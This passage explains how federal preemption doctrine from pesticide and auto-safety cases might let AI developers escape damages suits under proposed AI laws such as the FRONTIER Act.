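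In Durnell, the Court distinguished warnings about safety, which the EPA reviews, from claims about how well a pesticide works, which the agency doesn't check and which people can still sue over. No federal agency approves AI models before sale, and none would under the FRONTIER Act, so a developer would have trouble arguing that a jury had contradicted a federal decision about its model. That argument would become much stronger if Congress later created a licensing agency. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion that costly approval systems also protect large companies from smaller competitors, so the biggest developers might have two reasons to accept licensing.

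Congress can make an accidental shield less likely by stating that a law doesn't block damages suits, as the FRONTIER Act largely does and as Anthropic has asked. Courts may still block some suits despite such a statement. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because holding Honda liable would have conflicted with a federal safety standard, even though Congress had included a clause preserving such suits.

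A shield won through preemption comes with whatever duties the federal law already imposes. Monsanto must report new evidence of harm, and the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years and can suspend sales to prevent an imminent hazard. These duties matter, but how well they protect the public depends on the EPA's work. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, but the Supreme Court still ruled that the agency's approval of a label can block suits.

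For AI, the federal duties could be much weaker. Congress might pass a law that requires developers to publish safety plans and also bars every state requirement concerning catastrophic risk. If courts treated damages awards as state requirements, a developer could escape a suit over a catastrophe in exchange for following a plan it wrote itself.
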